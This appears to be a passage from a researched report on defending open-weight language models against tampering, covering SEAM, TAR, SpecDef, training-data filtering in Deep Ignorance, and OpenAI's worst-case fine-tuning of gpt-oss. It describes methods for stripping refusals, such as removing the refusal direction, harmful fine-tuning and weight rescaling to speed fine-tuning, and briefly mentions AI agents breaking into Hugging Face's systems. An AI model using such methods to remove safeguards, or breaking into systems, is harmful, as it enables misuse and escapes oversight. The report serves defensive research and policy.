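If the two gradients point in opposite directions, g_h · g_b is negative and the ordinary loss goes up. SEAM trains the model to make the gradients oppose each other as much as possible, so that an attacker who fine-tunes it for harm ends up with a model that is bad at everything. Wang and colleagues call such a model self-destructive.

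Self-destruction happens only if someone fine-tunes the model. Kuo and colleagues trained TAR and SEAM versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured how often each attack produced a harmful answer on three sets of harmful requests.

| Request set | Defense | No attack | Reply prefilled | Refusal direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | None | 13% | 20% | 85% |
| | SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% |
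| | TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% |
| AdvBench | None | 5% | 10% | 97% |
| | SEAM | 0% | 7% | 96% |
| | TAR | 4% | 13% | 62% |
| HarmBench | None | 7% | 11% | 97% |
| | SEAM | 1% | 10% | 93% |
| | TAR | 29% | 27% | 33% |

SEAM gave almost no protection once the refusal direction was removed. TAR did better, although its training had never included this attack. Kuo and colleagues give two incompatible figures for TAR on HarmBench, 33% here and 77% in a second table that should report the same search, but TAR did better than SEAM with either figure.

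The figures for removal are also close to a worst case. The researchers tried 96 variants of the edit and counted it as successful on a request if any variant got a harmful answer. With a single variant, chosen beforehand on separate requests, the success rate on BeaverTails was 58% for SEAM and 6% for TAR. On HarmBench it was 8% for SEAM and 40% for TAR.

Oddly, the TAR model gave harmful answers on HarmBench 29% of the time without any attack, compared with only 7% for the undefended model. Qi and colleagues had seen something similar in the released biosecurity model, which answered some harmful requests that the original would have refused. Training a model to withstand tampering can apparently make it refuse fewer harmful requests in ordinary use.

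Kuo and colleagues then simulated removing the refusal direction during training, an approach similar to TAR's, and report that this cut the attacks' success by 10% to 20%. Mark Russinovich of Microsoft later noted that variants of the attack still succeeded against this defense in roughly half to two thirds of cases.

### Hardening as slower training

Individual defenses kept failing, but a better one might still have succeeded. Rosati and colleagues asked more generally what any defense against fine-tuning could do, and concluded that it could slow down the attacker's training. The developer can't intervene after release, so it can only choose starting weights from which harmful training takes as many steps as possible.

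The mathematics of optimization gives the number of steps that training needs. For a loss that is smooth and, near the starting point, shaped like the inside of a bowl, the fastest method that uses only gradients is certain to come within ε of the minimum after

k ≥ √( 2L‖θ₀ − θ*‖² / ε ) − 1

steps. Here θ₀ stands for the starting weights, θ* for the weights the attacker wants to reach, and L for the greatest curvature of the loss, meaning how sharply its slope can change. Quadrupling L roughly doubles the number of steps. For ordinary gradient descent on a loss without the bowl shape, the corresponding number grows with the square of L.

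This leaves a defender with three options. The first is to increase the distance between θ₀ and θ*, but a model trained on a lot of text already starts close to θ* for most tasks anyone would fine-tune it for. The second is to trap the attacker at a point where every small step increases the attacker's loss, but such points are rare in large networks and hard to find, and an attacker can escape them by adding a little randomness. The third is to raise L.

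A made-up loss with two weights, ½(ca² + b²), shows the effect. With c = 1, gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 reaches the minimum in a single step. If the defender raises c to 1,000, any learning rate above 0.002 makes the weight a overshoot by more each time, so the attacker has to use about 0.001. At that rate b shrinks by only 0.1% per step and takes 693 steps to halve, even though the loss is no different along b than before.

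Rosati and colleagues built SpecDef, a method that does this to a real model. It picks some weight matrices and finds the few directions in which each one stretches its input most. It multiplies the stretching in those directions by a large constant, then inserts an extra layer next to the matrix to shrink those directions by the same factor. The two changes cancel, so the model's answers stay the same while the curvature rises. They proved that the curvature rises to at least a chosen level, and needed under 15 seconds to treat ten layers of OpenAI's 20-billion-weight open model.

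The proof assumes that the loss is smooth, which the paper considers reasonable for fine-tuning large models, and the formula above also requires the bowl shape. The proof also assumes that the attacker fine-tunes in the usual way, without trying to undo the defense. The paper calls this the safety regime, as opposed to a security regime with motivated attackers. How far the curvature rises depends on how the model's matrices line up with one another, so some models may need changes to more layers. The formula gives a number of steps that is always sufficient. No gradient method can guarantee fewer steps on every loss of this kind, but a particular model may need fewer.

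The protection fails in the security regime. Rosati and colleagues proved that an attacker with sufficient knowledge can restore fast training with only a linear increase in the size of the model. The result covers SpecDef and a broad class of similar methods. The made-up loss helps show why this is possible, though it is not their proof. An attacker who knows that the defender steepened the loss along a can rescale it, replacing a with a/√1000, and the loss becomes an ordinary bowl again.

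Linear growth is bad for the defender. In encryption, each bit added to the key doubles the work of guessing it, so a defender can get far ahead of any attacker with little effort. Here, the attacker's extra work grows only in proportion to the defender's. The theorem also assumes knowledge that many attackers would lack, but someone can build that knowledge into a program for others to use, as happened with abliteration.

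The theorem does not cover defenses that work other than by slowing training, and the paper that proves it recommends looking for those. It also does not cover attacks that involve no training, which a slower convergence rate does nothing to stop. SpecDef would also hinder honest users, because it slows fine-tuning on any data. A hospital that wants to adapt the model to its own records would face the same obstacle as an attacker.

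Russinovich (2026), in *Fool's Gold*, describes a defense that, like TAR, simulates an attack during training, in this case the removal of the refusal direction. It trains the attacked model to give fluent answers with one critical detail wrong, rather than to keep refusing. On seven of the eight models he tested, between 51% and 90% of the attacked model's answers to hazardous requests contained a flaw that a judging model rated as fatal, which was 27 to 84 percentage points more than for undefended models under the same attack.

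Russinovich does not claim that this stops extraction. He drew 64 answers from one of the models, combined the details on which they agreed, and recovered a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the requests. He recovered considerably more from some other models. The defense fails if the developer has already published an undefended version, and it does not protect the unaltered model against jailbreak prompts. He also leaves open how to ensure that the false answers are safe, which is a serious gap when the subject is chemistry.

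### What a measured cost is worth

Supporters of tamper resistance can reply that it is still useful despite these results. Qi and colleagues mention the TL-15 rating, which certifies that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A buyer can decide whether that is long enough. Tamirisa and colleagues similarly write that attackers can eventually circumvent tamper resistance, but that it raises the initial effort an attack requires and should supplement other measures.

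The comparison shows what the claims about TAR lacked. A TL-15 rating specifies the attacker, the tools and the time, and an independent laboratory does the testing. The claim that TAR resisted "thousands of steps" of fine-tuning did not specify the kind of fine-tuning or how many attempts the attacker could make, and it came from the people who built the defense.

Unlike a safe, a model is also easy to copy once somebody has removed its safeguards, and it gets cheaper to break every year. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about models that could assist in biological attacks, cites published estimates that computing hardware gets about 1.4 times cheaper per year for the same performance, and that better algorithms bring the combined figure to 4.2. Over three years, costs would fall by a factor of 2.7 from hardware alone, or 74 with better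 algorithms. On the faster trend, a safeguard that should still cost $10,000 to break in three years has to cost about $700,000 to break today.

Current costs are far below that. The post estimates that the 10,000 steps of fine-tuning that data filtering withstood in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) cost about $200, or two cents a step, on a model of about 7 billion weights. At that price, the 66 to 126 steps that undid TAR would cost between one and three dollars. These are rough calculations, and steps differ in size. The largest open models are also more than a hundred times bigger than that model, and nobody had published measurements of how resistance changes with model size. But removing the refusals of an ordinary 70-billion-weight model cost less than $5 in 2024, so the post's estimate would have to be too low by several orders of magnitude for TAR to price out a determined attacker.

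A safeguard also can't raise an attacker's costs above the cost of training an equivalent model without it, because the attacker would then train one instead. The post's author concludes that safeguards of this kind can at best delay misuse while people develop other defenses, such as better detection of biological threats, and doubts that present ones delay it much. Somebody planning a biological attack also has to pay for a laboratory, so a few thousand dollars of computing would deter only people who could not have afforded the rest.

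By the 1972 standard, TAR gets the same result as ordinary refusals, since it only affects how long it takes to change the protection. The best argument for TAR is that it protects against the accidental damage companies do when they fine-tune a model on their own data, because no adversary is searching for the one setting that works. When Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned two of their TAR models on economics texts, accuracy on economics questions rose by about five points, while accuracy on hazardous questions changed by no more than about two. Even this benefit may depend on the subject. The retest with harmless biology restored most of the suppressed knowledge, so a pharmaceutical company could undo the protection by accident.

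## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data: Deep Ignorance

TAR and similar defenses start with a model that has already learned dangerous material and try to keep anyone who has the weights from using that knowledge. A developer can instead leave the material out of the training text. If a model never learned how to make a virus spread more easily, removing its refusals produces a model that will answer questions on the subject but has little useful information to give.

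*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this idea at a larger scale than most public research. Kyle O'Brien of EleutherAI, a nonprofit that trains open models, and Stephen Casper of the UK AI Security Institute led the study. Their team trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on the same text with material on dangerous biology removed, and then attacked them. None of the models had refusal training, so the tests measured only how much dangerous knowledge the models contained and how quickly an attacker could add what was missing.

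### Sorting the training text

The main training text consisted of about 410 million web documents. A smaller final batch contained more science and more worked instructions. The team filtered both in up to two stages:

1. *Keywords.* Llama 3.3 70B extracted technical terms from 15,231 papers that the creators of the WMDP test had picked as related to biological threats. The team dropped terms that were also common in ordinary biology papers, which left 6,178. Any document with fewer than two of these terms went straight into the training set, and about 92% of the web documents did.
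2. *Classifier.* A small language model, fine-tuned on about 198,000 labeled documents, read what the keywords had caught and let through whatever it judged harmless.

The "strong" filter skips the classifier and discards every document the keywords catch, which was 8.4% of the web documents and 9.4% of the final batch. The "weak" filter differs only in using the classifier on the final batch, where it discarded 5.0% of documents. Filtering added little to the computation for training, only 0.83% even in a version that used the classifier throughout.

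It is also imprecise. In one test the keyword list caught 98% of the target documents, but only 44% of the documents it caught were targets. The team accepted many false alarms because a model can learn from whatever a filter misses. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) calls getting accurate labels a critical challenge for the method. The paper proposes steering the unwanted knowledge into particular weights during training, so the developer can delete them afterwards.

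### What the filtered models did not know

The team measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP's biology questions, the same proxy that TAR's developers used, but found that shortcuts could inflate scores. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and three language models that saw only the answer options all guessed right on the same 405 of the 1,273 questions. The team therefore used two stricter versions, one that drops those 405 questions and one in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. Random guessing scores 25% on both.

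| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology questions that are hard to guess | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Biology answers rated separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests, including MMLU | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

Filtering hardly changed general ability. The biology scores are harder to interpret because even the unfiltered model had little of the tested knowledge, so filtering could not lower its scores much. It scored 53% on the full WMDP biology test, compared with 72% for Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size that Meta trained on far more text. On the two stricter versions, it scored only about 18 and 11 points above chance. The filtered models fell to about chance on the second version but stayed above it on the first, and the team suspects this is because they had learned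 general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions.

### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

In the main attack, the team fine-tuned the models on the WMDP papers about biological threats for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, which took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. The filtered models resisted this attack far better than models protected by circuit breaking, a kind of fine-tuning that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text. The team reports a more than tenfold improvement over earlier methods.

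Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not raise the filtered models' biology scores. An organization that adapts a filtered model to unrelated work is therefore unlikely to restore the dangerous knowledge by accident.

The team also tried adding false information, an idea close to Russinovich's. They had a language model rewrite the biology papers to include errors and mixed the results into the final batch of training text. This didn't help, and on several tests it raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because it made them more familiar with the subject.

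*Deep Ignorance* concedes that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. Anyone equipped to run 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. The team expects good training data to be the attacker's main difficulty, since WMDP's creators reported spending over $200,000 on their datasets and questions, compared with an estimated $200 for the computing. That figure may overstate the obstacle, because the papers used in the attack came from PubMed, a public index of medical research, and an attacker doesn't need to write test questions. Truly hazardous material would be harder to collect, and nobody knows how much of it an attacker would need.

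Smaller experiments were much less favorable to filtering. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained models with up to 1.03 billion weights, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed the documents most closely related to medicine, up to a fifth of the text. The largest filtered model then needed 100,000 tokens of medical text, roughly the length of a novel, to predict unseen medical papers as well as an unfiltered model.

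Glarou and Jaggi also tried a stronger method. Every 50 training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, making the model worse at predicting them. An attacker then needed 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many. Glarou and Jaggi still call both amounts small, and the larger is only 0.01% of the text the model was trained on.

Much of the gap between 100,000 tokens and 305 million probably comes from what the two studies measured. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, while answering the WMDP questions requires particular facts. Glarou and Jaggi also searched for the learning rate that made the attack fastest, whereas *Deep Ignorance* reports its main attack at a single rate, chosen after some tuning. The learning rate can decide whether an attack works. In tests of a different kind of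 safeguard, *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) found that too low a rate recovered nothing and too high a rate destroyed the model.

A model that starts out knowing less does not necessarily learn more slowly. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual medical tokens instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both gaps grew with model size. But when Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned their own token-filtered model, it caught up after 230,000 tokens, only about twice as many as a document-filtered model needed.

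### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it. The *Deep Ignorance* team had Claude write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the summaries of biology papers, then tested the models on the questions with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models did well when the summary was in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

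Deep Ignorance points out that someone who can find the right document can also read it without a model's help. This limits the danger as long as the model only repeats what the document contains. But a more capable model could also combine several documents, correct a mistake or adapt a method to the available equipment, and a multiple-choice test on a single summary does not measure these abilities.

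### Same answers, different learning speed

In October 2026, Domenic Rosati, who had earlier worked out how far a defender can slow an attacker's training, challenged the main result with Carbo and other colleagues in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They took the published unfiltered and strongly filtered Deep Ignorance models and changed the weights without changing the answers. The filtered model then learned much faster.

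The change uses a feature of attention, the part of a language model that combines information from different words. For each word, the model uses separate tables of weights to compute two lists of numbers, a query and a key. Only the products of queries and keys affect the rest of the computation, so multiplying all the query weights by 8 and dividing all the key weights by 8 leaves every product, and therefore every answer, the same. The edit requires no data or training.

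A made-up model with two weights shows why this affects learning. Suppose its output is q × k, with q = 1 and k = 0.1, and an attacker wants a higher output. Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to how strongly the output depends on it, so q moves in proportion to k, and k in proportion to q. A small step of size η therefore raises the output by about

η(q² + k²).

| Version | q | k | Output | Rise per step |
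|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.01η |
| q × 8, k ÷ 8 | 8 | 0.0125 | 0.1 | 64η |
| q ÷ 3, k × 3 | 0.33 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2η |

All three versions give the same output, but the second learns about 63 times faster than the first, and the third about five times slower. In a real model, the best factor has to be found by experiment.

Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned the models on WMDP's biology questions for 293 updates of four questions each, and set aside 100 questions for testing. The last column gives the median number of updates before a model first got 60% of its training questions right.

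| Model | Query weights multiplied by | Training accuracy | Accuracy on unseen questions | Updates to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered | 1 | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered | 8 | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

Rescaling made the filtered model match the unfiltered one in training accuracy and speed. It also made the unfiltered model slower to attack than the filtered one, although the unfiltered model's training data included all of the dangerous text.

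The paper also explains why removing information can't guarantee that a model will be slow to learn it later. It measures information as mutual information, which is zero when knowing one thing doesn't help you predict another. If a filter works perfectly, the weights have zero mutual information with the documents it removed. But this describes only the released model, not how its weights will respond to further training.

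The paper proves this with a model that has a single weight, a. The input x is either 1 or −1, the correct answer is x itself, and the model outputs a × x. At a = 0 the output is always zero and reveals nothing about the answer. The error is ½(a − 1)², so one step of gradient descent with step size 1 moves a to 1, and the model is then always right. It learns this quickly because the input already contains the information it needs. Similarly, a language model that was never trained on text about a dangerous pathogen has still been trained on a lot of ordinary biology, which can help it learn the missing facts.

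### How much the challenge proves

Rosati and colleagues write that the original results are "simply artifacts of the parameterization chosen to represent the model", but their evidence supports a weaker claim. The near match is in training accuracy. On unseen questions, the filtered model still trailed by six points after rescaling, down from almost 15. With only 100 test questions and three runs per version, the six-point gap could be chance, but so could part of the improvement.

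The result for the slowed unfiltered model is less important than it looks, because that model already had the knowledge. It got 53% of the full question set right before any fine-tuning, and rescaling does not change its answers. After the attack, it got only 42.7% of the unseen questions right. The two figures come from different sets of questions, but they suggest that the fine-tuning damaged the model. An attacker would have done better to use it without fine-tuning.

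The attack also differed from the original one in that it ran for 293 updates instead of 10,000, trained on exam questions instead of scientific papers, and used plain gradient descent. The paper notes that other optimizers need their own analysis, and *Distance Is Not Enough* found that plain gradient descent recovered nothing from any model at the settings it tried. Rosati and colleagues did not rerun the long attack on rescaled models, which would be the most direct test of the original claim. Their paper is a preprint, and no reply from the Deep Ignorance team is known.

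Even so, the challenge weakens the claim that filtered models withstand 10,000 steps. An attacker can easily try several rescalings, just as they could try several learning rates against TAR, so a fair measurement has to use the fastest version of the attack. The paper's discussion is more careful than its opening. It says the result limits what can be certified by removing information alone, and that filtering may still be useful.

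### Nothing left to guard

Filtering the training data keeps dangerous knowledge out of the model, much as the armed services kept secrets off their other computers by buying separate ones for secret work. In the terms of 1972, filtering is not a protection mechanism, because it involves no check on whether a subject may access an object, and so an attacker has no check to bypass or tamper with.

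Filtering does not make an open-weight model tamperproof, because its owner can add the missing knowledge by fine-tuning or by pasting it into a prompt. How hard this is depends on how easily the owner can find the material elsewhere, so filtering is most useful for knowledge that is rare and hard to assemble.

Filtering also treats all users alike. Multics could let Jones read a file and refuse Smith, but a filtered model lacks the same knowledge whether its user is a vaccine researcher or a terrorist. For hosted models, *Deep Ignorance* suggests keeping the knowledge in a separate database that only trusted users' sessions can search. Ordinary access controls could guard that database, restoring the kind of check the 1972 panel had in mind.

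### Hacking and other general skills

The evidence for filtering comes from subjects made up largely of specific facts. *Deep Ignorance* proposes that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to comply. To test this, the team attacked a model with 1.7 billion weights that other researchers had trained on text without toxic and harmful content. The filtered model was only slightly harder to fine-tune into harmful behavior than an unfiltered version, and it was easier to jailbreak with a series of examples in the prompt.

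Hacking fits neither category well. Some of it is specific knowledge, such as the details of a published flaw, which a developer could filter out. But much of it is skill at reading code and noticing where it does something its author did not intend, which programmers also need to fix bugs. Karger and Schell broke into Multics mainly by understanding how it worked. A filter that removed this skill would have to remove much of the programming text in the training set, which would make the model worse at programming, one of its most common uses.

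None of these studies tested filtering against hacking. The Deep Ignorance team labeled WMDP's cybersecurity papers as text to keep when training its classifier, so that the filter would stay focused on biology. Filtering out hacking knowledge might also make models worse at ordinary programming. Glarou and Jaggi found that removing medical documents made their models worse at biology questions, a subject they wanted to preserve, and programming overlaps with hacking at least as much as biology does with medicine. A model could also learn a skill from scattered fragments that the filter misses. Rathi and Radford recount that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from occasional phrases in English web pages. Filtering would also give little protection against an attacker who connects the model to the internet, because an agent that can search the web can look up the details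 of a published flaw that its training left out.

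## Releasing weights on the assumption that refusals will be removed: gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. It had trained both to refuse harmful requests but did not assume the refusals would last. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to bypass refusals or to be more harmful, and that OpenAI could not then add protections or revoke access.

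OpenAI therefore removed the refusals itself, trained the larger model to be as dangerous as the company could make it, and assessed whether that version was still safe enough to release.

### An attack by the developer

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) reports the tests. Developers of earlier open-weight models had published how often their models refused unsafe prompts, which is a poor guide to how an altered copy will behave. The OpenAI team considered an attacker who had technical skill, specialist training data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

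They first trained the model further, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. This brought its refusal rate close to zero without harming its general ability. They then trained one version for biology and another for hacking. The biology version practiced with a web browser on specialist datasets, including laboratory protocols in which it had to find errors that another model had inserted. The hacking version practiced on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a deliberately flawed system to retrieve a hidden string.

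The team judged the results against OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. Under the framework, a model is rated "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get anyway, in creating known biological threats. The team compared the results with those of a version of o3 without refusals. o3 is a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High. The table gives the biology results.

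| Test | Human baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against humans | Against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological threats | About 20% (experts) | Above | Lower |
| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on know-how | 63% (80th-percentile expert), 80% (experts' most common answers) | Between the two | One point higher |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 42% (median expert) | Below | Lower |
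| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% (80th-percentile expert) | Below | Lower |

The released model scored about zero on the long written answers because it refused to give them. Testing only the released model would have missed that it could outscore experts after retraining.

Wallace and colleagues also compared the fine-tuned model with three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. It was generally the strongest of the four in biology, but clearly ahead only on the unpublished protocols.

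Training for hacking barely helped. The gain on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error, and no model completed any of five simulated network attacks unaided. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as giving up too soon or wasting time on slow commands. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

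OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biology out of the training text and roughly halved several biology datasets. The halving made no visible difference, since gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a comparable model trained without the halving. Halving a dataset is a much weaker intervention than the near-complete removal in *Deep Ignorance*, because the model can still learn plenty from the remaining half.

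OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned models did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity, and the company released the weights.

### What the outside reviewers could check

OpenAI showed its method to METR and SecureBio, two nonprofits that assess AI risks, and to the researcher Daniel Kang. These reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 marked urgent. It declined, for example, to rerun every test with stronger supporting software, because it expected little gain. SecureBio ran its own biology tests, in which the fine-tuned model performed about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

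METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was wise. METR (2025) wrote that OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and that the first results OpenAI shared came from o4-mini, not gpt-oss. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and removed a reference to an unpublished draft at OpenAI's request, though it said its conclusions did not change.

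METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for High but did not share them or the reasoning behind them. This is a serious gap because o3 had already beaten the expert baselines in three of four biology tests, falling short only on the test on published protocols. Outsiders can see that the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored close to o3, but not how close o3 was to the High threshold. It may have been quite close, since OpenAI had begun treating its ChatGPT Agent model as High in biology a month earlier.

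A determined attacker might also do better than OpenAI did. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that they used small datasets and simple tools, and that restoring the filtered biology documents might help more than their method had. But OpenAI used the training software it uses for its own reasoning models, which few attackers could match in 2025.

However, the released weights are permanent, while the test measured what people could do with them in 2025, and attackers can improve on that. Fine-tuning on a few examples and letting a model reason for longer have both raised models well above their advertised abilities, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). METR also pointed out that an attacker could have more resources than OpenAI's did. A biology start-up might retrain the model extensively for legitimate reasons and publish the result, a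 case OpenAI had put out of scope.

### Why the comparison has two parts

A provider of a hosted model can test the model together with its refusals and filters, because users get only the combination, but a developer that publishes weights has to judge the model without those safeguards.

Let C(θ) be the dangerous capability of a model with weights θ, and let A be all the changes that a plausible attacker could afford, including no change at all. The worst case is

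W(θ) = the largest value of C(a(θ)) for any change a in A.

The OpenAI team's argument for release depends on two conditions. The absolute risk must be acceptable, meaning W(θ) is below some threshold T. The marginal risk must also be small, meaning W(θ) is not much greater than W(m) for the best model m that people can already download.

The OpenAI team tried only some of the possible changes to gpt-oss, so they may have underestimated W(θ). They did not fine-tune the rival models at all, so they used C(m) instead of W(m), and C(m) cannot be higher. Using C(m) makes gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was, which strengthens their finding that the marginal risk was small. It doesn't affect the absolute condition, where the only known error is the possible underestimate of W(θ), which would make gpt-oss look safer than it is.

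The marginal condition isn't enough by itself, because small increases can add up. Suppose the threshold is 50 points on some test, the best available open model scores 40, and each new release adds three points. Every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, yet the fourth release scores 52. Wallace and colleagues warned about this, writing that even small open models might reach High if progress continued.

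### When the argument stops supporting release

The reasoning behind gpt-oss supports releasing a model's weights only while the model would be tolerable without its safeguards. Once W(θ) exceeds T, the same reasoning counts against release, and better refusal training does not change this conclusion unless it survives tampering.

Open models moved toward that point in 2026. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models were 5 to 22 months behind the best closed models, depending on the task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the gap at only several months. If open models cross a threshold within months of closed ones, a developer that waits for the frontier to become dangerous before changing its release policy has little time to do so.

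The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cybersecurity and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's hacking or biology tasks, so an attacker would not have needed to remove refusals. The cybersecurity comparison with Claude is less certain because Claude refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the test.

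None of this proves that an open model has crossed OpenAI's High threshold, which only OpenAI can apply. But the argument that o3 is below High and gpt-oss is no better than o3 was about 2025, and a developer releasing a model close to the 2026 frontier would need new tests to reuse it.

### What other developers do

Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, first posted in October 2025, identified gpt-oss as the only known case of reported fine-tuning attacks on a frontier open-weight model before its release. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed four kinds of evaluation suited to open weights and reviewed 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four standards, and most met none.

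In November 2026, Z.ai and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published detailed guidance. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call fine-tuning attacks a necessary test before release. They would judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced attacker could extract from it, and set the threshold lower than for a closed model of equal ability, because one skilled team can strip the safeguards for everyone else. The framework sorts models into zones:

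- *Green:* the developer publishes the weights, because the risk is acceptable even for versions without refusals.
- *Yellow:* the developer releases the model in stages, restricts who can download it, or offers it only as a hosted service while it evaluates the weights.
- *Red:* the developer suspends the release.

The green zone applies the same absolute condition as the gpt-oss decision, but the framework sets no numerical thresholds of its own. It relies on a holistic judgment that also considers how well society could absorb the harm. Tse and colleagues recommend lighter checks for models well below the closed frontier. This makes sense if the frontier is only slightly dangerous, but a model can be well below a very dangerous frontier and still above T.

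Their example of a staged release is Z.ai's own GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners tested it first, then Z.ai offered broader access through its service, and it published the weights after completing its safety evaluations. This gave defenders some time to prepare, but it could not stop people from removing the refusals once the weights were public.

### Laws and bills

The European Union's AI Act covers open-weight models but does not ban their release. According to Tse and colleagues, developers of the most capable ones must evaluate them, run adversarial tests and report serious incidents. Somebody who modifies a model can become its legal "provider" if the change significantly alters its capabilities or systemic risk. In principle that could include a person who removes refusals, but regulators would have to find whoever uploaded the altered file. China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply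 to both open and closed models but concentrate on content control, intellectual property and users' rights, according to Özcan and colleagues.

The White House's voluntary safety review apparently excludes open-weight models. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, attributes this partly to a campaign by Nvidia and others against restrictions on open models. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, reports that Nvidia and Microsoft were among more than 250 signatories of a letter urging targeted measures instead of sweeping limits. OpenAI and Google signed days after the letter came out, and Anthropic did not sign (Masnick, 2026).

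Several bills would let the government stop a dangerous model:

- Senate negotiators have drafted one that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let Washington block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
- The FRONTIER Act in the House would allow the government to halt deployment, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*
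- Anthropic's draft would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to stop a model. The threat would have to be near-term, exceed $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths or serious injuries, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

Neither Baker Botts nor The News International mentions any duty to test a model with its safeguards removed. A power to halt an open-weight model works fully only before its weights are published. Slater complains that many proposals assume one company controls distribution and everything downstream, and he credits open-source developers with getting California lawmakers to correct some of these mismatches.

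MacCarthy argues that a government could still ban a dangerous open model after release, because most people get weights from platforms such as Hugging Face or run them on rented servers, and American law can reach both. A ban would make such models harder to get, but it would not reach private copies or foreign hosts, and MacCarthy relies on cooperation with China to deal with the foreign hosts. He also rejects the claim that testing open models is pointless because anyone can remove their guardrails. He replies that people can defeat closed models' safeguards too, but this overlooks that a closed provider can withdraw access. A better reply, based on the gpt-oss study, is that testers can remove the guardrails before they measure the danger.

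### Publishing and withholding

Most of the benefits of open weights depend on the same freedom that lets people remove refusals. Researchers can examine a model's internals and check its developer's claims. A hospital can keep patient data on its own machines, and a small language community can train a model that commercial developers would neglect. The Next Web reported that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in 2026.

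Henry Papadatos of SaferAI considers the defensive argument overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. He said a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital cannot. Open weights may also help attackers find weaknesses in similar closed models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

The strongest argument for withholding weights is that a developer can still publish them later, after better tests or better defenses against biological threats, but cannot take them back once they are published. This favors waiting when W(θ) is uncertain and may be close to T. Özcan and colleagues would therefore let developers release a model openly only if there is credible evidence that they can mitigate its risks, with intermediate levels of access for other models.

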